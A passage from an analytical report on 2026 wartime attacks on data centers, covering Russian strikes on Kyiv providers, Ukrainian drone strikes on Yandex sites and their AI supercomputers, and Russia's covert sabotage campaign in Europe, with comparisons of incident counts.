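A strike in Kyiv can also disrupt service far beyond the city. The provider Crazy Network said that a strike on a central traffic exchange facility there had cut off its customers in the capital, Vinnytsia and the Khmelnytskyi region.

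Omega Telecom is an even clearer case because it sells connections to more than 300 other providers in over 260 cities. Its Kyiv data center had just 159 racks on 900 square meters, according to 24 Канал's *Ще один дата-центр у Києві повністю зупинив свою роботу після російських атак*. When the building closed, engineers had to rebuild connections for a large part of the industry through other sites.

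### Datagroup, Cosmonova and the value of a second site

Russian strikes hit Datagroup and Cosmonova on 25 September, and both said their customers' data was safe. Datagroup kept its services running by moving them to backup sites. It did so again on 19 October, after a ballistic missile destroyed all the equipment at one of its data centers, as The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026) reported. Cosmonova had copies of its data in several places, but when the second strike knocked out its building, the services running there stopped.

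Datagroup evidently had enough spare machines ready to take over most of its services, while Cosmonova did not. Copies of the data did not account for the difference between the two companies.

The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because Cosmonova's site was hit twice in about a day, which left no time for repairs. Datagroup's success is also self-reported, and the company has not published how many customers relied on the equipment it lost in October.

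Other operators were in between. Parkovy's owners gave up the building but said they had set up their clients' data at backup sites in the European Union. The hosting company CityHost was still trying to start its backups on machines abroad after the strike and could not tell customers how long this would take, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia strikes data centers again with Kyiv facing internet outages* (2026). MiroHost lost its Ukrainian servers, but about 95% of its clients operated outside Ukraine and noticed nothing.

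Ukraine's internet as a whole kept working because it doesn't depend on any single company or building. The country has thousands of internet providers, with many routes linking them to one another and to foreign networks. When a building goes offline, the networks connected to it detect the loss and reroute their traffic if they have another connection with enough spare capacity. Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, reported eight direct hits on its facilities in ten days, but the national network stayed up.

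Frolenkov expects outages of a few hours and slower, less reliable service, but not a nationwide shutdown. His main worry is that duplicate equipment, spare routes and sites abroad are expensive, and many providers do not have enough of them. Each strike also uses up some of the spare capacity that limited the effects of the last one, so services may not hold up as well after a year of such attacks as they did in September.

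### Protection

On 25 September President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine's military leadership had approved additional measures to protect data centers and other communications sites. He made senior officials personally responsible for carrying them out but did not publish the details. According to CNews, the options include putting facilities underground, moving them abroad and relying more on cloud services. OBOZ.UA's *Один із українських дата-центрів повністю припинив роботу після російських ударів* (2026) reported that the government also set aside 518.3 million hryvnias, a little over $10 million, to back up state information systems. That is a modest sum for a national program and would not pay for a large data center.

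Ukraine's air defense stopped about 55% of Russia's new jet-powered drones in September, according to Zelensky's figures in Adevărul's *Atacurile masive cu drone ale Rusiei au un scop*. Ukraine is also short of Patriot interceptors, which it needs against ballistic missiles like the one that destroyed Datagroup's site.

Operators have adopted secrecy as a cheaper defense. Oleksandr Fedienko, a member of parliament who used to head Ukraine's internet association, said operators were moving data to other data centers and no longer disclosing the addresses. This is sensible for a few dozen racks, which fit into an ordinary building, but a large AI facility is too big to hide.

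### What Russia hoped to achieve

Russia's defense ministry said on 26 September that it was hitting data centers because they process and transmit intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces. RTVI says Ukrainian data centers also work with the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that analyzes battlefield data and helps choose targets inside Russia. By this argument, each data center that Russia disables reduces the Ukrainian army's ability to find and strike targets.

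*Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026), published by The New Voice of Ukraine, summarizes an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group that tracks the war daily. ISW believes Russia is attacking data centers mainly to damage Ukraine's economy and the digital services that civilians and businesses use every day. It argues that Russia's ground offensives failed in 2026, so the Kremlin is searching for "alternative defeat mechanisms" and has added data centers to targets that already included ports, railways and warehouses. Two days later, ISW described the wider bombing campaign as a probable attempt to make Ukraine capitulate by spring 2027.

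ISW's explanation fits the known effects better. The strikes interrupted home internet, websites and television, and Fedienko said the authorities had seen no sign of damage to military communications or government networks. His statement is not conclusive, because Ukraine would be unlikely to disclose such damage during the war. But after weeks of missile and drone attacks, the only military service publicly known to have stopped was a television channel.

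The defense ministry also weakened its own case on 27 September by posting a picture of a drone with the caption "Digital detox" and the comment "Mandatory!", as Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reported. The joke makes sense only if ordinary Ukrainians are losing the internet.

Still, the military explanation is probably partly true. An army at war uses commercial phone and internet networks, and some of the damaged buildings may have held equipment that mattered to it. But Russia's descriptions would fit almost any large telecoms company, and under the rules that also apply to the Gulf strikes, a building must itself contribute to military action to be a lawful target. Revenge may also have played a part. Vladimir Putin said on 25 September that Ukraine "must feel" Russia's retaliatory strikes, and within two weeks Ukraine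 was retaliating in kind against Yandex.

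## Ukrainian strikes on Yandex and its AI supercomputers, October 2026

Yandex runs Russia's main search engine, with about 70% of the market according to the news site Infobae. It also provides taxi, food delivery, payment and cloud computing services. On 8 October 2026, less than a month after Russia's first September strike on a Kyiv data center, Ukrainian drones hit one of the company's five data centers. Within three days they had hit two more. Two of the buildings housed Yandex's three supercomputers, AI training clusters built from American-designed chips.

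### Three strikes in four days

| Date | Site | Supercomputers there | What Yandex admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night of 7 to 8 October | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Chervonenkis and Lyapunov | A fire; the whole site stopped |
| 9 October | Kaluga | None | Part of the equipment stopped working |
| Night of 10 to 11 October | Vladimir | Galushkin | The whole site stopped |

The three sites had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, according to Antoniuk (*Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, 2026). Yandex at first reported only a power problem in one availability zone of its cloud. Later on 8 October it confirmed the drone attack and said it did not know whether it could restore the equipment at Sasovo (Cyprus Mail, *Russia’s Yandex says unclear whether data centre can be restored*, 2026). By December it had still not disclosed the extent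 of the damage, according to CNews. The best outside evidence is from Vladimir, where satellite images published by the broadcaster RFE/RL show that drones hit five of the nine buildings, according to Centrum.cz (*Ukrajinské drony smetly superpočítač Galuškin*).

The target at Sasovo was unclear at first. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* pointed out that the data center stands on the grounds of a machine-tool factory that supplies Russia's defense industry and has been under British sanctions since 2024. But President Zelensky soon acknowledged that Ukraine was attacking data centers, and the strike on Kaluga the next day left little doubt that Yandex was a target, whether or not the Sasovo factory was one too. The Ukrainian arms maker Fire Point said its drones had knocked out several modules at Kaluga, and the Russian news agency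 Interfax later described the damage in the same way.

Ukraine then struck other companies' data centers. On 14 October a drone hit one in Balakovo, in the Saratov region, owned by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. On the night of 18 October another drone hit a data center owned by the internet company VK in the Leningrad region. VK said its services kept running, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). Mint describes the Sberbank site as still under construction, while Aktuálně.cz's *Po ukrajinských útocích se z internetu vytratili ruští boti* calls it Russia's largest data center and reports that the strike did not disrupt its operation. Both accounts may be right if only part of the site was finished.

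### Failures in Russia and beyond

On 8 October NetBlocks measured Yandex's network at about 70% of normal connectivity (Antoniuk, 2026, *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*). A few days later the figure was 60%, according to *תעלומת הבוטים האנטישמיים* in the Israeli newspaper Globes (2026). NetBlocks measures how much of a network outsiders can reach, which gives only a rough idea of how many services have failed.

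The cloud business lost computing, storage and database services. It had about 64,000 customers in mid-2026, but Yandex has not said how many the strikes affected. After the first strike, the company moved work to its other sites and limited customers' ability to create new servers. After the third, it said the whole platform was in emergency mode. Yandex's AI assistant, Alice, and the smart-home devices it controls stopped working in some households.

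The outage also affected many people who had never heard of Yandex Cloud. T-Bank and the online shops Ozon and Wildberries had trouble with their internal systems, and several news websites, including that of the state agency RIA Novosti, went down, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. Some Yandex Pay users saw a balance of zero, and passengers had difficulty ordering taxis through Yandex's app. The pizza chain Dodo could not take orders online or sell to customers in its restaurants, according to UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*.

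Users in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Armenia, Belarus and Serbia also reported failures. Yandex sells services in several of these countries, and a customer in Almaty may depend on a server in Russia without knowing it. Yandex's Kazakh company said its specialists were working to stabilize the service. No one has published an estimate of how many people outside Russia lost access.

### Why the third strike mattered most

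A source familiar with Yandex's systems told The Bell, an independent Russian outlet, that the company could cope with losing one data center. Losing two would cause serious problems, and losing three could stop its core services.

Spare capacity explains why. Suppose a company has five equal data centers, each running at 60% of capacity. Together they do the work of three full ones. If one fails, the other four can take over its work by running at 75%. If two fail, the remaining three have to run at 100%, leaving no room for busy evenings. If three fail, the last two can do only two thirds of the work. Yandex's position was somewhat better than this because part of Kaluga kept working, but it still had to choose which services to restore first.

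The three sites were in different regions, but Ukrainian drones could reach all of them. After the third strike, Yandex advised cloud customers to consider other recovery plans and not rely solely on switching between its zones. It had already arranged for three rival providers, including VK Cloud, to take in customers who wanted to leave. A week later, a drone hit VK's data center. Customers who moved there had gone from one target to another in the same campaign, much as Kong had when it moved its service from the UAE to Bahrain.

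The outage was much wider because many unrelated businesses relied on Yandex and failed together, as with the shared buildings in Kyiv. Yandex also runs so many everyday services itself that people could lose their taxi app, email and means of payment on the same day. Relying on one company is convenient and cheap in normal times, and few customers had reason to plan for losing three sites in four days.

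Russian law requires companies to store Russians' personal data in databases inside the country, so they have less freedom than Ukrainian providers to keep backups out of reach in the European Union. Amazon now holds more than 15 petabytes of data for over 60 Ukrainian organizations. Russia's storage rules were probably a bigger obstacle to keeping backups out of reach than the 2019 "sovereign internet" law, which Russian military bloggers blamed, according to Infobae, but which is mainly about state control of internet traffic.

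Some Russian companies have begun to look for data centers abroad. A manager at the cloud company ITGlobal.com told the newspaper Kommersant that interest in data centers in Kazakhstan had grown, and two other industry sources said that some companies were already moving, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*. Nobody has said how much data they are moving.

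### Recovery by December

Yandex restored the main functions of its advertising service on 20 October. Vedomosti reported that by 23 October the company had restored access to 90.47% of the data customers kept in its cloud, and that it opened a new site that day. The key functions of all its services were available again by 29 October, according to Yandex's *Яндекс объявляет финансовые результаты за III квартал 2026 года* (2026). In the same statement, the company withdrew its revenue and profit forecasts for the year because it could not yet judge the effect of the attacks.

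Yandex ultimately recovered 97.16% of the customer data in its cloud. It said on 10 November that it could not recover the other 2.84% because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had no backups on the platform, as Interfax's *"Яндекс" восстановил доступ к 97% клиентских данных в Yandex Cloud* reported. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. These figures come from the company and measure the share of data recovered, not the number of businesses that lost something they needed.

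Yandex Disk, which stores people's photos and documents, did much better. By 30 November users could open 99.99% of their data, and Yandex had not confirmed any case in which every copy of a file was lost. Disk automatically kept copies of each file at different sites, so it could deliver the file if one copy was readable. In the cloud, customers had to turn on backups themselves, and some had not. Yandex now turns them on by default for new virtual machines, though customers can opt out.

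Yandex recovered far faster than Amazon did in the Gulf, where AWS had restored only a few services after six months. Yandex still had two undamaged data centers and part of a third in the same country, and it said it had bought spare capacity and equipment in advance. Its engineers built a new availability zone in 13 days, a job that usually takes months. Amazon also faced further Iranian strikes in Bahrain in July, and Yandex might have recovered much more slowly if it had been attacked a second time.

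Two days after the first strike, Yandex changed its terms of service to exclude liability for outages caused by drone attacks, leaving customers to bear some of the losses. Yandex said that the law already provided for this and that many of its services already had such a clause.

### What happened to the supercomputers

The three supercomputers contained 3,776 Nvidia A100 chips. Chervonenkis had 1,592 and Lyapunov had 1,096, according to Mynavi News' *ロシア大手ITサービス「Yandex」のデータセンター2拠点がドローン攻撃で損傷。約2,700基のGPUを擁する施設も停止* (2026). Galushkin had the other 1,088. In November 2021 Chervonenkis was 19th on the Top500, a list of the world's most powerful supercomputers. By June 2026 it had dropped to 101st, and the fastest machine on the list was more than 40 times as fast as Yandex's three combined.

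The supercomputers were also a small part of what Yandex had at these sites. Nvidia rates an A100 at up to 400 watts, so all the chips would draw about 1.5 megawatts, and perhaps twice that with the rest of their servers and cooling. That is roughly 3% of the three sites' combined capacity.

In early reports, Tom's Hardware judged from the size of the fire at Sasovo that the two supercomputers there had probably not survived, and, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), the Russian science publication T-invariant concluded that the strikes had put all three out of action indefinitely. On 26 October Yandex said for the first time that the supercomputers were undamaged. It said it was already setting them up at new, separate locations and intended to keep using them to train language models. CNews noted that Yandex did not say when they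 would start working again.

Nobody outside Yandex has publicly confirmed this, and the company had reason to reassure investors because it was due to report its results three days later. But the claim is plausible. Yandex's engineers rebuilt racks of storage drives and recovered files from them, so a good deal of hardware evidently survived. Most likely, the strikes destroyed other servers and parts of the buildings, while the supercomputers lost power and had to be moved. They may also have needed cleaning or repairs that the company did not mention.

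The often-repeated estimate that replacing damaged equipment would take up to six months comes from an unnamed source cited by Kommersant. Infobae presents it as an admission by Yandex, which an anonymous remark can't support. The estimate also seems to cover damaged equipment in general, most of which would be ordinary servers and cooling and power equipment.

Replacing the AI chips would be harder. The United States restricts exports to Russia of the A100, its successor the H100, and systems that contain them, so Yandex could not legally buy an identical cluster. Tom's Hardware expected that Yandex would have to train future models on Chinese infrastructure if it had lost the machines. If the chips survived and only the building and power supply need replacing, export controls matter much less.

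Yandex has not said whether it lost any checkpoints, but enough copies of its finished models survived for it to release a new AI agent. It began testing the agent, which can browse websites and make phone calls for users of Alice, in November and opened it to everyone on 2 December, according to Prime's *"Яндекс" открыл доступ к персональному ИИ-агенту для всех пользователей Алисы AI* (2026). Each user's agent gets a separate remote server, so Yandex must have had spare computing capacity by then. This doesn't show whether a half-finished training run was lost, but most of the supercomputers' work was on a smaller scale. Centrum.cz reports that they ran more than 200,000 jobs a month. If every chip had worked around the clock, that would average about 14 chip-hours per job, so restarting most of them would be little more than a nuisance.

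### How much time Russian AI lost

T-invariant claimed that the strikes set Russian AI back by years, assuming that the chips were ruined and that Yandex would need years to replace them. Yandex later said the chips had survived.

Multiplying the share of computing power a company loses by the time it goes without it gives a rough estimate of the delay. A former head of Yandex's Ukrainian business told RFE/RL that the company had lost half or more of its computing power. If Yandex also lost half of the computing power it uses for AI training, for the full six months, it would lose the equivalent of three months' work, or six months' work if all training stopped. The delay could reach years only if Yandex went without the chips for years.

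The estimate leaves out some things that could make the delay longer. Engineers who spend October recovering customers' data can't spend that time improving models. Damage to ordinary servers can also slow training, because Yandex trains models on them as well as on its supercomputers. Valery Stromov, who runs its Alice business, told Forbes in September that an automatic system assigns servers to model training at night, when fewer people are asking questions. With three sites damaged, the remaining servers had more daytime work and probably less time for training.

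Yandex could also shorten the delay by postponing minor experiments and giving its best remaining machines to its most important model. It had presented a new large model, Alice AI Foundation LLM, on 21 September, so it did not urgently need another. On 29 October it said that it would keep developing its own foundation models and that its plans for AI had not changed. A delay of a few months therefore seems more likely than one of years, though this estimate relies heavily on what Yandex has said about its supercomputers. Yandex's main Russian rival in AI, Sberbank, has its own supercomputers, and there is no report that the strikes damaged them.

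### Retaliation in kind or an attack on Russian AI

Explaining the strikes, Zelensky told reporters, "We always respond in kind," and added that Russia had attacked and was still attacking Ukraine's data centers. The strikes also fit a wider campaign. Benson (2026) notes in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* that in the preceding months Ukraine had increasingly attacked infrastructure that Russia's largest businesses depend on.

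Others saw a different purpose, or at least a different result. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) presented the strikes as a setback for Russian AI. Aktuálně.cz suggested that Ukraine may have been partly motivated by the ambitions of Yandex and Sberbank, which make Russia's two leading AI models, YandexGPT and GigaChat. The choice of targets gives this some support, because drones hit both sites with supercomputers and then a large data center that Sberbank was still building. Hitting an unfinished data center would do little to interrupt payments immediately, but it could limit Russia's future computing power.

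Even so, retaliation explains the pattern better. Kaluga had none of the supercomputers, and neither did VK's site, as far as anyone has reported. Yandex was the obvious target for a government that wanted ordinary Russians to experience what people in Kyiv had experienced in September. A large data center was likely to contain AI chips whether or not Ukraine cared about them. No Ukrainian official has publicly said that the aim was to slow Russian AI, and a state with a policy of sabotaging a rival's AI would presumably want the rival to know why it was being attacked.

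Retaliation is no stronger a legal justification for Ukraine than it was for Iran, and Ukraine, unlike Iran, has joined Additional Protocol I, which bans reprisals. Zelensky's remark does not show that the Russian armed forces were using these buildings. The factory next to the Sasovo site would strengthen Ukraine's legal case only if the factory was itself a lawful target.

### Did Russian bots fall silent?

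A few days after the strikes, Zelensky told the Warsaw Security Forum that it had become "a little easier to breathe" on many social media platforms because there were fewer bots. Many people had been sharing a chart from Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites. The chart showed bot activity from Yandex's network falling to 54.7% after the Sasovo strike and to 0.3% after the Vladimir strike, according to The Kyiv Independent's *No, Ukraine's strikes on Yandex data centers didn't cripple Russian influence ops*.

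The chart was genuine, but it showed what Cloudflare calls bot traffic, which includes any automated request to a website. Most of Yandex's came from crawlers, the programs that visit web pages so that a search engine can list them, and these stopped when the data centers did. The chart did not measure the fake social media accounts that praise the Kremlin, which are also called bots. Cloudflare said that malicious bots had moved to other networks and that there was no evidence the strikes had disrupted social media manipulation, according to The National's *Russian bots and influence operations 'weren't disrupted by Ukraine strikes'* (2026).

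Researchers who directly track propaganda accounts also found no collapse. Observator News' *Nu, trolii ruși n-au dispărut după atacurile asupra Yandex* reports that Valent, which follows about 40 disinformation networks worldwide, saw no significant change in how much they posted. Poland's state research institute NASK recorded no significant decrease between 30 September and 11 October. A Polish minister said the country's security service had evidence of a radical decline, but the service has not published it.

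The best evidence on the other side comes from Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body that followed 5,201 suspicious accounts on Facebook and Telegram in Ukraine. TechRadar's *Russian bot activity plunged 84% after Ukraine hit Yandex data centers* (2026) gives the daily figures:

| Date | Messages from the suspicious accounts |
|---|---|
| Before the first strike | 4,032 |
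| 8 October (Sasovo stops) | 660 |
| 9 October (Kaluga partly stops) | 2,231 |
| 10 October | 4,585 |
| 11 October (Vladimir stops) | 4,711 |
| 12 October | 2,704 |

The two drops came just after the two complete shutdowns, so some of these accounts may well have depended on Yandex's servers. But the center published no comparison with ordinary accounts. Outages hit banks, mobile operators and news sites across Russia on 8 October, and people who ran fake accounts by hand could have lost their connection too. Within two days, the accounts were posting more than before. The monitoring ended on 12 October, so it is unclear how long the second drop lasted.

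The center said it had seen no significant overall decline across Russian bot farms. Zelensky's office later told the BBC that he had been talking about the general mood on social media.

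## Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe

Russia publicly lists the data centers it hits in Kyiv, but it denies attacking anything in the European Union or NATO. Governments there accuse it of running a covert campaign of arson, explosions and other sabotage since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* reports that the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute that tracks the campaign, found a 16% rise in sabotage in the twelve months to September 2026. Amateurs hired for a single job carry out most of the sabotage, which makes the campaign cheap and hard to trace but limits what it can damage.

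### From the Kremlin to the hired arsonist

European governments expelled large numbers of Russian intelligence officers from embassies in 2022. Russia has since relied more on criminals, according to Hindustan Times' *Russian sabotage attacks surged across Europe in 2024* (2025). IISS thinks the Kremlin probably sets the priorities and leaves the intelligence services to run the operations. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, frequently recruits local people for sabotage, according to *Russia’s Shadow War Against the West*, a study by the American think tank CSIS.

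The officer usually works through intermediaries, who find the person who lights the fire, pass on instructions and arrange payment. Some of these intermediaries are former members of the Russian mercenary group Wagner, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Moscow Times (2026). The recruits, or proxies, often answer an offer on a messaging app and are paid in cryptocurrency, according to RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*. Fosse 107's *How Russia is using disposable agents from Ukraine to sabotage Europe* puts the pay at a few hundred to several thousand euros per task. Some recruits only take photographs or carry a package, and they may not know what is in it or what it is for.

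About 95% of the known perpetrators were one-time agents with no formal ties to Russian intelligence, according to figures from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, as reported by The Odessa Journal. If police catch one of them, Russia loses nobody it trained. The prisoner can usually give investigators only a screen name and a payment record, which may lead to another country. Kinga Redlowska points out in RUSI's *Russia's 'disposable' saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026) that money crosses borders quickly while legal cooperation is slow.

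Failed attacks also cost little. Ten at €5,000 each would total €50,000, less than the cost of guarding one factory around the clock for a year. Redlowska argues that even failed attacks serve Russia's purposes by creating fear, using up security resources and testing how governments respond.

The weakness of the method is the quality of the recruits. *The scale of Russian sabotage operations against Europe's critical infrastructure*, an IISS study by Charlie Edwards and Nate Seidenstein from August 2025, compares the system to the gig economy and describes the proxies as poorly trained and prone to detection or failure. An untrained person can set fire to a warehouse beside a public road, but would have trouble getting into a guarded data center and probably would not know which equipment was most critical to the site. The officer who gave the order is far away and cannot correct mistakes.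 Recruits therefore tend to attack what they can easily reach, even when another target would matter more to Russia.

This limit is becoming less reliable. IISS describes a growing group of semi-skilled proxies who use more complex explosive devices, and Russian intelligence officers still carry out some operations against high-priority targets themselves. Arrests do not stop the organizers. According to UA.News' *Europe is under threat from Russian sabotage operations*, IISS found signs that one network was coordinating attacks in several countries, and that separate, possibly competing networks may be operating, so police could break up one without disrupting the others.

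### The parcel fires of 2024

In July 2024, parcels caught fire in courier networks in Germany, Poland and Britain. Lithuanian prosecutors say the parcels were posted in Vilnius and that people linked to the GRU organized the operation. One parcel ignited on the ground at Leipzig airport, and the head of Germany's domestic intelligence service later told parliament that only luck had kept it from igniting in flight.

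At least 20 people in Lithuania and Poland later faced terrorism-related charges, according to The Moscow Times. The newspaper also cites a Washington Post report that the parcel fires may have been trial runs for attacks on cargo flights to the United States and Canada.

The case also shows how organizers can get around recruits' lack of skill. The person who posted a parcel did not need to know how to build what was inside, because someone else had built it, and nobody had to break into an airport, because the courier company delivered the parcel there. IISS suggested in 2025 that Russian services may have realized they had gone too far and risked a major crisis with NATO, which could partly explain why recorded sabotage fell in the first half of that year.

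### The Polish railway explosion of November 2025

In mid-November 2025 an explosion damaged the railway between Warsaw and Lublin, on a route that carries supplies to Ukraine, but killed nobody. Hindustan Times' *Russia’s alleged sabotage campaign in Europe raises fears of attacks* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Donald Tusk later suggested the attackers had meant to destroy a train. Tusk told parliament that the suspects were two Ukrainian citizens who worked for Russian intelligence and had escaped to Belarus. Poland responded by ordering the last Russian consulate in the country to close.

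This attribution comes from Polish officials. No court has confirmed it, and none may ever hear the case if the suspects stay in Belarus. But Poland was specific about who they were, and ACLED's *Europe and Central Asia Overview* (2025) also describes the attackers as pro-Russian agents. If Tusk is right, using Ukrainians would have had a second benefit for Russia, because their arrest or exposure could turn Poles against the many Ukrainian refugees in the country.

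This railway line was more closely tied to the war than the parcels were, because its trains help supply Ukraine. No guard force can watch the whole length of a railway. A data center is much easier to guard, but the power lines and fiber routes that serve it are also too long to watch in full.

### Leipzig and the autumn of 2026

On 4 August 2026 a worker at Leipzig airport found a drone laden with explosives near a Ukrainian Antonov cargo plane. The airport is a hub for the courier company DHL, and NATO and Ukraine use it for military supplies. Investigators suspect that a second drone collided with a DHL plane soon after the airport suspended operations, according to the Reuters report *Russian sabotage attacks in Europe up 16%, IISS says* (Holton, 2026). The number of drones is uncertain. *Germany blames Moscow for Leipzig drone attack, closes consulate and cultural center* (Thomas, 2026)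 mentions three, one of which reportedly struck an Antonov without exploding.

Germany officially blamed Russia on 1 September. Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt said the police investigation, the pattern of the attack and intelligence findings proved Russian responsibility, and that the drone had features consistent with Russian technology. But Proto Thema's *Πώς έφτασε η Γερμανία να κατηγορεί επισήμως τη Ρωσία για το drone* notes that the government published no specific evidence of a direct link. On 12 September, Euronews' *Drone attack on Leipzig* (2026) reported clues that apparently pointed to a Russian intelligence service. Germany's decision to close a consulate and seek new EU sanctions gives the accusation some weight, because a government is unlikely to take those steps based on a guess.

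Although the weapon was a drone, this was attempted sabotage rather than a strike like those on Kyiv, because Germany and Russia were not at war. Fences help against most saboteurs but do not stop a covert drone.

Arsonists attacked drone factories in Estonia and Poland the same month, and Slovakia said it had foiled a similar plot against a factory that makes Ukrainian drones. Deschide.md's *Amenințare pe față* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Vladimir Putin had personally ordered more sabotage against NATO countries because neither the fighting nor talks with Washington had made Ukraine accept his demands. The claim comes from unnamed people familiar with American intelligence, so outsiders cannot check it, but it fits the timing of the attacks. Attacks on ground stations of the Starlink satellite network followed in the autumn.

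On 24 November Britain warned companies that supply Ukraine's armed forces that they might be the next targets. The National Protective Security Authority, the part of the domestic security service MI5 that advises businesses, said attempts to sabotage defense-related sites in Europe had increased in recent months. Most of them involved arson, according to Fakti.bg's *WSJ* (2026). Irtafax's *Кількість російських диверсій у Європі зросла на 16% за рік* (2026) reports that the warning also covered firms further down the supply chain. A company that supplies computing to a drone maker could reasonably conclude that the warning applied to it.

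The IISS figures suggest that the attacks have become more dangerous without becoming much more frequent. The institute identifies three waves:

| Wave | Incidents | Average per month | Where they were concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to March 2025 | 55 | 11 | Germany (51%) |
| September to December 2025 | 61 | 15 | Poland (36%) |
| August and September 2026 | 25 | 12 to 13 | Poland (24%), Germany (20%), Baltic states (20%) |

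Incidents were no more frequent in the latest wave than in the one before, but arson attacks rose from seven in the year to September 2025 to 14 in the year to September 2026, and incidents with explosives rose from four to 11. These numbers are small enough that a few cases more or fewer would change the trend, but an explosive near a loaded aircraft could kill more people than all the earlier incidents combined. IISS recorded no casualties in the operations it reviewed, but warns that a mass-casualty attack is now possible.

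The report covered in Butt's *Russian hybrid attacks could cause 'mass casualty event' in Europe, report warns* recommends that NATO countries say publicly what level of harm would trigger what response. The Wall Street Journal objects that this would tell Russia how much it can do without consequences. Both points are sensible, but at present each government decides how to respond after each attack, which suits an attacker who stays just below the level that would unite the governments.

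### Why the counts differ

ACLED's *Testing the waters*, the widest of the well-known counts, lists 190 suspected Russian incidents from January 2022 to April 2025 in a region that includes Ukraine and Moldova. Only 70 of them are classed as sabotage, arson, flammable parcels or attacks. The largest single category, with 59 incidents, is drone flights over places such as military bases. The others include spying, vandalism and radio jamming.

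The Associated Press has counted 145 incidents since the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, including cyberattacks and propaganda as well as physical damage. It counts a case only if Western officials have blamed Russia, people linked to Russia, or its ally Belarus. This rule keeps out rumors, but it also makes the total depend on how willing governments are to accuse Russia in public, so a country with a cautious government can look safer than it is.

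ICCT's list is closer to what most people would call sabotage, but it still includes more than fires and explosions. *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) added 41 cases, bringing the total to 151 between February 2022 and February 2026. One entry concerns 11 people arrested in Serbia, whom investigators linked to green paint poured over Jewish sites in Paris and pig heads left outside mosques. Such acts can do political harm, but they are little help in judging the danger to an electrical transformer.

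PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute, found 110 cases of sabotage in three years, according to Hvylya's *110 Sabotage Acts in Three Years*. Arson and explosive attacks were the most common category, with 34 cases, but 20 cases were public disorder. Other sources define sabotage differently. RUSI counts photographing infrastructure if it is part of an operation, and S&P Global's *What is the outlook for Russia-directed sabotage in Europe?* (2025) includes cyberattacks and information operations.

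IISS has used different measures in its two studies. For the first, in August 2025, Edwards and Seidenstein combined their own monitoring with data from ACLED and from Bart Schuurman of Leiden University (2025). They gave each incident a confidence level and left out several well-known fires, including those at arms plants in Wales and Germany in 2024, because they found no credible link to Russia. They counted more than 30 suspected sabotage operations in 2024, almost four times as many as in 2023. CSIS counted 34 attacks in 2024, which gives the IISS figure some support. Agreement between IISS and ACLED is weaker evidence because IISS used ACLED's data.

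The IISS study of November 2026 also counts intelligence activity, so its total is much higher. Reports about the study give each category's share of incidents but not the total. If 14 arson attacks were 16% of all incidents and 11 explosive incidents were 12%, the total was about 90. The same calculation for the year before gives about 100, so the total fell by roughly a tenth while sabotage rose by 16%.

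| Source | Period | Incidents | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED | January 2022 to April 2025 | 190 | Suspected Russian activity, including 59 drone flights |
| ICCT | February 2022 to February 2026 | 151 | Sabotage, arson, attempted explosions and other hostile acts linked to Russia |
| Associated Press | From February 2022 | 145 | Incidents that Western officials have blamed on Russia or its allies |
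| Hvylya, for PISM | Three years | 110 | Sabotage, vandalism, assassination plots and public disorder |
| IISS, November 2026 | October 2025 to September 2026 | About 90 (calculated from shares) | Sabotage and intelligence activity |
| CSIS | 2024 | 34 | Russian attacks |
| IISS, August 2025 | 2024 | More than 30 | Suspected sabotage with a credible link to Russia |

Press accounts also contain mistakes. Butt says Poland had 24% of all attacks in the year, but The Insider gives that share only for August and September 2026. The Insider must be right, because 29 of the roughly 90 incidents were in Poland, which is nearly a third. Fakti.bg says sabotage rose by 14%, while the other reports say 16%.

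The drone flights are the least certain part of the larger totals. *Russia's UAV Campaign Over Europe* (Edwards, Fox O'Loughlin and Bearn, 2026) reports that no government had publicly attributed a drone sighting to Russia by July 2026. The study covers sightings over airports, bases and energy sites from August 2024 to February 2026, and Il Foglio's *Putin's unconventional war against Europe* (2026) emphasizes that it does not attribute all of them to Russia. Some sightings were probably hobby drones, ordinary aircraft or stars. Without its 59 drone flights, ACLED's total would fall to 131.

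Early suspicions about who carried out an attack can also be wrong. After explosions destroyed the Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022, many people in the West suspected Russia, but German investigators later came to suspect Ukrainians. ACLED cites the case as an example of how difficult attribution is. At the start of September 2026, around the time Germany blamed Russia for Leipzig, unknown people damaged power installations in two German states within 24 hours. The interior minister of North Rhine-Westphalia said he could not rule out foreign powers or far-left extremists, according to the Greek site Reporter.gr, which draws on Reuters. Incident counts depend partly on whether researchers include unresolved cases like these.

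Counts can also be too low. Investigators may record a well-disguised arson as an electrical fault, and governments sometimes keep a foiled plot secret to protect an informer. The most recent months are always incomplete because cases surface when the police make arrests, sometimes a year later. IISS warned that reporting delays might explain part of the lull in early 2025. The rise in arson and explosives is therefore better evidence than any total, because people are less likely to imagine or misidentify a burned factory than a light in the sky.

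### Has Russia attacked a data center in an EU or NATO country?

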